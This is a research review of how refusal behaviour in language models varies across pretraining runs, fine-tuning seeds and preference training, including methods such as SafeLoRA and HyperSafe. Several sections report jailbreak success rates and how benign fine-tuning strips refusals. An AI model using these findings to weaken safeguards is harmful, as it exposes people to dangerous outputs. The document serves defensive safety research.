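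### Why repeating the seed does not repeat the model

Differences in the initial weights or the order of the data could plausibly explain why two runs have different weak points. Chang and colleagues kept both the same in the reruns described earlier, but the models still correlated at only 0.844 on average. The correlation was 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset and 0.985 for models with the same base model. Repeating the seed therefore produced less than a fifth of the increase in similarity that comes from sharing a base model.

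The team also pretrained two hybrids, each with the initial weights of one run and the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

Tiny differences in GPU arithmetic make training runs with the same seed diverge. The weights of two such runs differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after one training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of training, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original run as a run with a different seed would be.

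Other neural networks are similarly sensitive. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, which produced about as much variation between runs as any other source of randomness. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny changes reliably send training down a different path early on, but that this sensitivity fades quickly. That may be another reason the post-training seed matters so little, since post-training starts from a network that is long past this early phase. (What a model reads at the very end of pretraining can still affect its later safety training, as *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports.)

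A developer who finds a run with few weaknesses therefore can't recreate it from the seed alone and has to keep the weights. We can be less confident in the exact figure of 0.844, because all the reruns were of the same base model. On harmless requests, models from the repeated seed agreed slightly less than models from different seeds, so the small increase in agreement from sharing a seed may not hold generally.

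### What differs inside the models

It is less clear which effects of a pretraining run survive later training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this in an artificial setting where they knew the right answer. They pretrained 278 small models on questions about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on angles between cities from both regions.

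All the models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except in borderline runs. Low pretraining loss was a poor predictor of generalization. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized best.

The cause seems to be the internal map of the cities that each model happened to form. When Yang and Park trained two poor runs to imitate a good run's internal map, the poor runs' accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good run's outputs instead didn't help. This is a toy problem with no safety training, but it shows that the same fine-tuning can succeed on one pretraining run and fail on another with nearly the same loss.

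Chang and colleagues found a similar result for refusal. Earlier researchers had traced refusal largely to one direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The further a prompt moves the activations along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. For each prompt, the team set one model's position along its own refusal direction to match the position in a model from another run. This closed about half the gap between the correlation for models from different runs and the correlation for models that share a base model. When the team assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before.

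So about half of the disagreement, at least for the one dataset they tested, comes from how strongly each prompt registers as something to refuse. The team also tried to predict a run's particular weaknesses from its base model, before any safety training. The predictions missed the thresholds the team had set in advance, so for now a developer has to do the safety training and test the result.

### Conclusions drawn from one model

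To find out which of two pretraining datasets leads to safer models, a researcher might train one model on each and compare them. Chang and colleagues checked how often this gives the wrong answer by taking every pair of datasets and every way of choosing one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order from their datasets' six-model averages, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

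The risk of a reversed comparison depends on how far apart the datasets are. It was 45.0% for datasets within one point of each other and 0.6% for those at least eight points apart. The true error rate is probably slightly higher than 23.4%, because the six-model averages include the models being compared.

As the variance formula implies, more base models help more than more post-training seeds.

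| Models trained on each dataset | Standard error of the dataset's average, in points |
|---|---|
| One base model, one post-training seed | 3.44 |
| One base model, four post-training seeds | 2.93 |
| Two base models, one seed each | 2.43 |
| Three base models, one seed each | 1.99 |

Getting down to one point would take about 12 base models. This requires a lot of compute, because a pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours and a post-training run about 30. A researcher without that much compute can use a public suite such as *DataDecide*, but it has only three runs per dataset at the largest model size.

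Rankings of attacks also vary between pretraining runs. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on another 67% of the time when the two shared a base model, but only 27% of the time when they came from different runs on the same dataset. Part of the disagreement is noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, but that noise affects both figures.

A developer about to release one model can ignore most of these results and test that model. The results matter when the developer pretrains a successor and wants to rely on the old tests. They also matter to anyone who builds a defence around the jailbreaks that broke one checkpoint, because only 0.5% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on all 75 base models after safety training.

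The differences between runs could be useful. The team considered a system that refuses whenever either of two models refuses. Combining models from different runs reduced the share of reliable jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as combining two models with the same base model, less than the factor of 1.5 the team had predicted. They detected no difference in how often the two combinations refused harmless requests. A developer would have to pay for a second pretraining run to get this gain.

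### Other safety data and larger models

These comparisons all use the same safety training. Chang and colleagues also tried replacing the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections. Models that shared a base model still agreed much more (0.966) than models from different pretraining runs (0.788), so the importance of the pretraining run isn't specific to the Tülu 3 safety data.

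But the correlation was only 0.558 between models with the same base model and different safety data. Changing the safety data altered the pattern of weaknesses more than a new pretraining run did. It also roughly halved the failure rate on the main dataset, from 49% to 25% by the judge's labels. At least in this one comparison, a developer's choice of safety data affected the result more than chance differences between pretraining runs did.

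Nearly all of the drop in correlation came from one of the two collections of test prompts. The original safety data included training prompts from that collection, and the replacement data didn't. The correlation was 0.390 on that collection and 0.821 on the other, a little above the 0.773 for different runs with the original safety data. The choice of safety data seems to matter more when the test prompts closely resemble it.

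It is unknown whether any of this holds for large models. The gap between sharing a base model and sharing only a dataset was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The gap may shrink as models grow, but the judge labeled 78% of attempts at 150 million parameters and 70% at 300 million as failures, which leaves less room for prompts to differ at those sizes. Commercial models are far larger and go through much longer post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which the experiments left out.

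A direct test would apply the same safety training to several pretraining runs of a larger model. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in their initial weights. Each took about 15,000 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times as many as one of the one-billion-parameter reruns, though on older hardware.

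## Does fine-tuning affect safety in the same way in every model?

Fine-tuning affects safety differently in different models. Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model comply with more harmful requests, but the increase can be negligible or very large, and some models become safer. Released models are usually trained further after the developer's safety training, because businesses and hobbyists fine-tune them on their own data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) suspect that most of these users don't know fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Since the starting model has usually had safety training already, the effect to measure is the change in safety between that model and the fine-tuned one.

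### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. When they updated all the weights, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell much less, by 14 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen.

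The fine-tuned models still seem able to recognize a harmful request. Guo and colleagues translated a Llama model's activations after each layer into the words they favored, and compared the strength of refusal words with that of compliance words. Before fine-tuning, the refusal signal was stronger in the late layers. Afterwards it still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal's lost margin over compliance, but this is weak evidence, since those activations almost entirely determine the next word. The damage was also easy to undo, which is stronger evidence. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. In a Llama model with extra safety training, forcing each answer to begin with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

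How differently the two models reacted to LoRA depended on the number of training examples. With 100 examples, both stayed below 5%. With 5,000, Llama reached 44.8% and Qwen only 9.1%. Each figure is an average of two seeds, which is too few to show how much results vary between seeds.

### Five seeds and a 9-point range

Fraser and colleagues used more seeds. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds for five epochs (passes through the data), saving a checkpoint after each epoch, for a total of 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. The team then used a judge model to count how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark each checkpoint fulfilled.

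Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations. It rose much less when Llama trained on its own answers, and with the Dolly questions it fell after one epoch. The increase therefore seems to come from unfamiliar content in the data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The size of the rise depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score was anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 at temperature 0.7. Could noise alone produce that range? If all five models were equally safe, the binomial noise in each score would be at most

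√(0.775 × 0.225 / 440) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. The highest and lowest of five such scores differ by 4.6 points on average, and by 9 or more about 1.2% of the time. But this was the most extreme of 20 settings at that temperature (two models, two datasets, five epochs). If the 20 were independent, the chance of finding such a range in at least one of them would be about 21%.

The seed very probably did change the models. That calculation overstates the noise, because the 2.0 points include variation from the choice of prompts, and all five models answered the same prompts. If sampling of answers causes half of the variance, the noise is 1.4 points and the 21% falls to about 0.1%. Fraser and colleagues also scored the models at temperature zero, which removes sampling noise, and models with different seeds still got different scores.

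It's less clear that the seed made some models safer overall. The seed could have changed the outcome on each prompt independently, as Jordan found for image classifiers, and the 2.0-point figure is consistent with that. Jordan's split-half check would help settle the question.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became less harmful on average after fine-tuning through the company's own interface. The interface's log lists a safety evaluation before release, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards. If so, the result is evidence more about OpenAI's service than about fine-tuning.

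### Four models with no common direction

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama and two Qwen models and found that fine-tuning did not shift safety in a consistent direction. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and four datasets whose answers a program can check: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, which combined two sizes of added weights with two choices of layers. They then used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify the models' answers to 1,840 harmful prompts.

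Harm generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell back. By the end, only Llama 1B was more harmful on average than at the start. The two 8B models were close to their starting rates, and Qwen 4B was safer. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning. The "after" figures use the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on each task, which a practitioner would probably deploy.

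| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered harm by an average of 3.7 points across the four models, but harm rose slightly in three of them. The whole improvement came from Qwen 4B, which had the most room to improve because it started at 27%.

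Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the spread across the four LoRA settings but no repeats with different seeds, so a difference between two settings or two models could partly be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points.

The two papers share three authors and one of the models, Llama 1B, but they disagree about how general the damage is. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, whereas Llama Guard flags harmful content, and a model can answer an unsafe request without saying anything harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama 1B, compliance rose over the five epochs while harmfulness fell. The prompts mattered too. Llama 8B fine-tuned on GSM8K was safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts with unambiguously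 harmful intent.

The starting models may also have differed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the chat versions. Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the versions without that training. If they used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and some of the rise may have come from the models learning to follow instructions.

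### When nonsense counts as harm

The two highest rates in the table, 48.7% and 35.8%, belong to Qwen models fine-tuned on ARC. Much of the apparent harm is probably a judging error, so these rates may not show that Qwen models fine-tuned on ARC fail as a group.

Fine-tuning on ARC trains a model to answer with a single letter, and some of the fine-tuned models then answered everything that way, including harmful requests. Fine-tuning on BoolQ had a similar effect. One model's entire reply to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder was "FALSE". None of these answers would help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard labelled many of the single letters from one Qwen 4B checkpoint as unsafe, as well as an empty answer from Llama 8B.

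A likely cause is that the judge was trained on ordinary prose and cannot reliably label a stray letter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the same problem with the garbled text that some jailbreaks produce, and reports that smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge. Models that break down more easily under fine-tuning may therefore look less safe than they are.

The error is large enough to change a study's conclusion. On ARC, harm rose by an average of 13.3 points across the four models, but by only 1.3 points in Llama 1B and 1.4 in Llama 8B. Nearly all of the average increase comes from the two Qwen models, whose scores are the least trustworthy.

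Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers alongside the safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2, and nonsense scores high. Among the Qwen 4B checkpoints, those whose answers had higher perplexity tended to have higher harm rates. A researcher who sees that pattern should read some of the answers, which may be nonsense, before concluding that a model has become dangerous.

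But incoherent answers don't show that a model is safe either. A model that answers only with a letter, such as "A" or "B", might still pick the harmful option if someone rewrites a request as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore suggest putting safety tests in the same format as the fine-tuning task.

### SafeLoRA

Some methods try to let people fine-tune a model without losing its refusals. SafeLoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced, edits the LoRA update after training has finished. It needs no safety data, only the weights of the model before and after its developer aligned it. For each layer it works as follows:

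1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: *V* = *W*(aligned) − *W*(unaligned). In practice this is usually the chat model minus the base model.
2. Compute *C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖, where ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *V*. Multiplying an update by *C* emphasizes the directions in which alignment changed the layer most and removes those it left alone.
3. Multiply the LoRA update Δ*W* by *C*, and compute the cosine similarity between Δ*W* and *C*Δ*W*.
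4. If the similarity is below a threshold *τ*, replace Δ*W* with *C*Δ*W*. Otherwise keep Δ*W*.

Suppose a layer has only two directions and alignment changed only the first, so that *C* keeps the first component of any update and deletes the second. A LoRA update of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0), and the similarity between the original and projected updates is 0.6. The method keeps the original update if *τ* = 0.5, but if *τ* = 0.7 it deletes the second component and whatever the model had learned in that direction.

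(*C* is a faster substitute for the exact projection, *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ, but the two aren't equivalent. If *V* is square and invertible, the exact formula gives the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged.)

The method assumes that *V* represents safety, but *V* also contains every other change the developer made to turn a text predictor into an assistant. That mix differs between models, and so does the right amount of editing. Hsu and colleagues got a good balance by editing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 7B but needed about 35% in Llama-3 8B. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes tuning the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 when applying SafeLoRA to four Llama and Qwen models.

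In the original tests, Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca gave no recognizable refusal to 86.7% of harmful prompts, and SafeLoRA reduced this to 6.7%. (Counting refusal phrases exaggerates the danger here, since GPT-4 rated the unprotected model's answers only 2.25 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.) Hsu and colleagues left out the Alpaca results for Llama-3, explaining that at a sensible learning rate its rate of answers without a refusal had risen by only about 3 points. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it excludes a model that had little for SafeLoRA to fix, so an average over the published results would overstate the benefit to the next user.

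Vishnubhotla and colleagues re-tested SafeLoRA on their four models. The table shows how the percentage of harmful answers changed between ordinary LoRA and SafeLoRA, using the most accurate checkpoint for each method.

| Model | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −4.0 | −2.5 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.8 | +3.1 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.5 | −5.8 | −43.0 | 0.0 |
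| Qwen3 8B | −1.2 | +4.0 | −17.1 | +1.1 |

The average is an improvement of 4.7 points. Without ARC, where SafeLoRA may have removed nonsense more than harm, it is 0.7 points.

Both 8B models became more harmful on Science10k and BoolQ, while the smaller models improved or stayed the same. The two increases on Science10k are more than four standard errors of measurement noise. It is still too early to conclude that large models fail as a group, because only two were tested, each figure comes from single runs, and the two checkpoints in a comparison may differ in LoRA settings or epoch.

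Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint in each case. It gave harmful answers less often than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 cases, but the comparison favors SafeLoRA because it sets the safest of many SafeLoRA checkpoints against a LoRA checkpoint picked for accuracy. In the remaining case, Qwen 8B on Science10k, even the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gave harmful answers more often than ordinary LoRA (6.6% against 5.7%), and it was 10 points less accurate. But on GSM8K, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints of both Qwen models were about 5 to 6 points more accurate than the LoRA ones.

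### Training only the refusal neurons

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models safer with fewer side effects. Because models refuse some harmful requests even before safety training, the researchers searched each model for a small set of neurons, under 1% of the total, that produces refusals by itself and without which the model stops refusing. They then safety-trained only those neurons' weights.

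With supervised fine-tuning, the technique lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 2.29 points compared with ordinary LoRA, averaged over three models and two benchmarks. The whole reduction came from Llama-3 8B, where the rate fell from 14.7% to 3.6%. The rate rose from 0.3% to 3.7% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.6% to 1.6% in Mistral 7B, but Qwen also refused fewer harmless requests, 6.8% instead of 28.4%. With DPO, no model did worse than with ordinary LoRA on either benchmark, so the difference between models also depends on the training method.

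To check that the choice of neurons mattered, Yu and colleagues compared training the chosen neurons with training the same number of random ones, using four seeds for each. The table gives the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | Refusal neurons | Random neurons | Difference (95% interval, resampling prompts) | 95% interval from the spread between runs |
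|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 20.3 ± 6.0 | 14.8 (11.5 to 18.6) | 6 to 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 ± 5.5 | 19.8 ± 3.4 | 8.5 (4.7 to 12.4) | 0 to 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 ± 2.4 | 12.6 ± 7.0 | 7.2 (3.8 to 10.9) | −3 to 18 |

Yu and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the 159 prompts while keeping the same trained models, so their intervals show how the difference would vary with new prompts but not with new training runs. The last column uses the spread between seeds instead. For Llama, the standard error of the difference is √(3.27²/4 + 6.00²/4) ≈ 3.4 points. Because there are only four runs per condition, the interval extends about 2.6 standard errors each way.

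Llama's advantage remains clear after this change. In 18 further runs with random neurons, the best score was 11.3%, which is worse than the 8.8% from the worst run with refusal neurons. Qwen's interval only just excludes zero, and Mistral's includes it. The method may well help Mistral, but four seeds aren't enough to be sure.

The results across seeds also show that a single run can make a method look better than it is on average. With refusal neurons, Qwen scored 6.9% in the main comparison but averaged 11.3% over the four seeds. Yu and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 5.5 points between Qwen's runs. Binomial noise on 159 prompts would produce at most about 2.5 points, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences between the runs.

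### A filter that worked on every checkpoint

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) got nearly uniform results in *HyperSafe* with a method that leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. A small side network, 3–4% of the model's size, uses the model's activations to estimate whether each prompt is harmful. Prompts it classifies as harmful get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual. A separate network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network for each new checkpoint from the model's average activations on 50 sample prompts.

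The team fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 22 datasets each. They trained the hypernetwork on the checkpoints from 18 datasets and tested it on the other four, then repeated this with two other sets of four, for a total of 12 held-out checkpoints per model. Before the repair, the checkpoints gave harmful answers to between 6% and 43% of the prompts in the BeaverTails benchmark. Afterwards, every checkpoint gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the prompts in each of the three benchmarks.

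An alternative repair, which fine-tunes the model on a single safety example, was far less predictable. Accuracy stayed at 87.2% for the Llama checkpoint for BoolQ but fell from 86.6% to 18.8% for the one for ARC. On the Qwen checkpoint for NQ-Open, a question-answering dataset, 11.9% of answers were still harmful after the repair.

HyperSafe may be more consistent because it doesn't depend on the balance between refusal and compliance in the fine-tuned model's last layers. It needs only some sign in the activations that a request is harmful, and Guo and colleagues found that a refusal signal survives fine-tuning. A safety technique can therefore work almost equally well on many checkpoints, at least when it doesn't depend on what varies between them.

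However, the 24 checkpoints come from only two starting models, and Aliev and colleagues report no repeats with different training seeds. The result is much stronger evidence of consistency across fine-tuning datasets than across model families. A new starting model would also need its own hypernetwork.

HyperSafe's effect on accuracy varied more between checkpoints than its effect on safety. Accuracy on the 12 Llama checkpoints fell by 0.8 points on average, and ten of them lost at most 0.4. The other two, for Dolly and AG News (a news-sorting task), lost about 3.5 points each, while the Qwen checkpoints for the same two datasets lost almost nothing.

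The protection also depended on which checkpoints the hypernetwork was trained on. When Aliev and colleagues removed the instruction-following datasets from its training, the rate of harmful responses on four held-out Llama checkpoints rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Removing the mathematics and code datasets raised it only to 0.08%. A user whose fine-tuning data is unlike anything in the hypernetwork's training set therefore can't assume the rate will stay below 1%.

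## Does preference training push every model the same way?

Preference training can push two models in the same direction but move one much further, even if they looked alike beforehand. In the best-controlled experiment so far, identical training made two versions of a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but one lost a third more of its refusals than the other. The preference data was general, not about safety, so the lost refusals were a side effect, much like the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

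### What the training rewards

For each pair of a preferred and a rejected answer, DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model. If *p* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer and *p*₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log logistic(*β* × [log(*p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred)) − log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected))])

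The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With *β* = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Keeping the preferred answer's probability the same and cutting the rejected one's to a quarter lowers the loss by the same amount. The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one, so DPO can lower it without making the preferred answer more likely.

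In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model or a program scores them. Training maximizes

average reward − *λ* × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e* raised to the power reward/*λ*.

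The starting model therefore affects the result even in theory. If the reward for complying with some request is 1 higher than for refusing it, and *λ* = 1, training multiplies the odds of complying by *e*, about 2.7. A model that complied 10% of the time will now comply 23% of the time, a rise of 13 percentage points, while one that complied 40% of the time will comply 64% of the time, a rise of 24 points.

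Neither objective explicitly includes refusal. If the preference pairs concern general helpfulness, or the reward is for correct arithmetic, the objective doesn't specify how the model should answer a request for a weapon. The model's answer depends on how it generalizes from its training.

### Six branches of one model

*Similar Models Learn Differently* tests whether models that start at the same level also respond the same way. The experiment began with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, taken early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Six branches of this checkpoint were each trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training up to that point.

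The branches differed only in the kind of text: educational web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, along with criticism or revisions of those drafts.

Every branch then got the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse, followed by the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of answers scored by AI. To measure what DPO did, the team defined refusal erosion:

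refusal erosion = (refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning) − (refusal rate after preference training)

Without this subtraction, a branch that started with more refusals could seem to resist DPO better than it did.

After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions. DPO then lowered the refusal rate to about 57% for the web-text branch and 64% for the safety-text branch. The table shows these drops in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

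| Benchmark | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The average difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 points between seeds, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 10 points. That interval is too narrow because only the supervised fine-tuning, DPO and testing were repeated for each seed. Pretraining on 500 million tokens happened only once per branch, so some of the 8.2-point difference could be due to chance in that stage.

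Luck is unlikely to explain most of it, though. A separate safety branch trained on a single pass through the safety text (219 million tokens) lost 35.3 points on XSTest, almost exactly as much as the original safety branch. A branch with no extra pretraining lost 37.8 points on average, so even the web text seems to have helped a little.

It is less clear that all six branches started level. The team compared each branch with the safety branch after supervised fine-tuning and found no significant differences, but with three seeds per branch, these tests had little power. Their joint test across the six branches gave *F* = 3.3, slightly above the 5% significance threshold of 3.1 for 18 models in six groups. The starting differences were small, however, and *F* rose to 16.4 after DPO.

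### Does the safety text have to come last?

The order of the training text mattered a lot. The team trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three benchmarks, refusal fell by 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first. Training on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text after the safety text had apparently eliminated the benefit.

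The content also mattered. Mathematics and the filtered web pages gave no protection, and writing about how AI should behave gave almost none, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. This suggests that the safety branch hadn't just memorized refusal phrases. The synthetic educational text gave partial protection despite having no safety content. After DPO, that branch's refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's (*p* = 0.59), whereas the other four branches refused significantly less often.

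So we don't know what provides the protection. A comparison of weight changes ruled out one simple explanation, that DPO had barely changed the safety branch. In the single seed checked, DPO changed the weights of the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same amount.

### The same pattern under reinforcement learning

The result also held with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. The team used it to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches reached about 59% accuracy, but the web branch's refusal rate fell 16.9 points, while the safety branch's fell only 6.1.

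On a second arithmetic task, finding common divisors, two models with the same test scores lost 18.2 and 10.5 points from their refusal rates. That difference varied more between seeds than the difference on the first task, and its 95% interval just includes zero.

The team then repeated the DPO comparison with Pythia-1B. The web branch's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 25.3 points and the safety branch's by 10.5, a larger difference than in OLMo. Part of that difference could come from the starting rates, since the safety branch refused 79.6% of harmful requests before DPO and the web branch 84.3%. The safety branch still finished 10 points higher.

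The difference in OLMo shrank to 2.3 points when the preferences came from votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website. This set of preferences was much smaller, and both branches lost less. The web branch lost 9.1 points and the safety branch lost 6.8, so the web branch still lost about a third more.

### When the effect vanishes

The protection depends on how large the final stretch of text is compared with all the text the model was trained on before it. When the team added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on 504 billion, the difference in erosion fell from 9.1 points to 3.0. (The 9.1 differs from the 8.2 above because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.) The standard deviation over three seeds was 4.5 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. At the end of OLMo's pretraining, after four trillion tokens, the difference was about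 0.5 points.

The later checkpoints might have been harder to change for some other reason, so the team also varied the amount of text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. There, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none. Both experiments suggest that the text has to make up at least about 0.1% of earlier pretraining.

This limits how a developer can use the result. One percent of four trillion tokens is 40 billion, and the team's collection of safety text came to 219 million. It is unknown whether a proportionally larger stretch would protect a fully pretrained model. The experiment is better evidence that two checkpoints can pass the same tests and still respond differently to the next stage of training. A developer who chooses between checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning should therefore test them again after preference training.

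The erosion figures are also better evidence about refusal than about harm. The safety branch refused more harmless requests as well, and a classifier that looked for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the branches. The refusal counts seem sound. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and when they relabelled a set of answers with WildGuard, the average difference between the branches fell only from 9.3 points to 8.2.

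### Three multimodal models

The OLMo branches were nearly identical by design. Released models differ in many more ways, and the effect of DPO can vary much more between them too. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three multimodal (image and text) models to decline questions that can't be answered from the image. Here a refusal means admitting that the evidence is missing, so the results concern honesty more than misuse.

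The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and SimPO. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO is a preference method that doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. The table shows the percentage of 900 unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
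| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

DPO raised the refusal rate by 27 points in InternVL3-2B, 5 in InternVL3-8B and 54 in Qwen. The average increase of 28 points is close to the result for InternVL3-2B but far from the results for the other two models.

The models started at different rates, so it is fairer to compare the net gain as a share of the questions each model answered before training. For DPO, the share was 31% in InternVL3-2B, 6% in InternVL3-8B and 83% in Qwen. For supervised fine-tuning, it was 86%, 87% and 92%. Supervised fine-tuning worked almost equally well on all three models, and so did ORPO. SimPO's gains were also consistent, but small.

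One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning and ORPO train the model directly to write the good answer, while DPO can lower its loss by making the rejected answer less likely. What the model writes instead may depend on what it already tended to write.

The two InternVL3 models differed by 22 points in their response to DPO, so a model's family doesn't predict the effect well. The Qwen and InternVL3 families are also related, because InternVL3's developers built these models on Qwen2.5 language models. Both facts make it hard to conclude that DPO works on the Qwen architecture but not on InternVL3.

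Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the two models furthest apart have seven and eight billion parameters. The starting refusal rate doesn't explain it by itself, because the model that started in the middle gained the least.

Several explanations remain. The developers trained their models on different images and conversations, and gave them different post-training, before Suresh and colleagues began. A learning rate or a value of *β* that suits one model may also change another too little. The random seed may also have mattered, because the researchers evaluated only one trained model for each combination of model and method. Their confidence intervals for DPO's effect extend only about 2 to 3 points either side, but, like Yu and colleagues' intervals, they come from resampling the test items, not from repeating the training.

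Repeating DPO on each model with several seeds and a range of settings would help narrow down the cause. If InternVL3-8B caught up at a higher learning rate, developers should tune DPO separately for each model. If it didn't, they would have reason to look for a trait that makes the model resistant.

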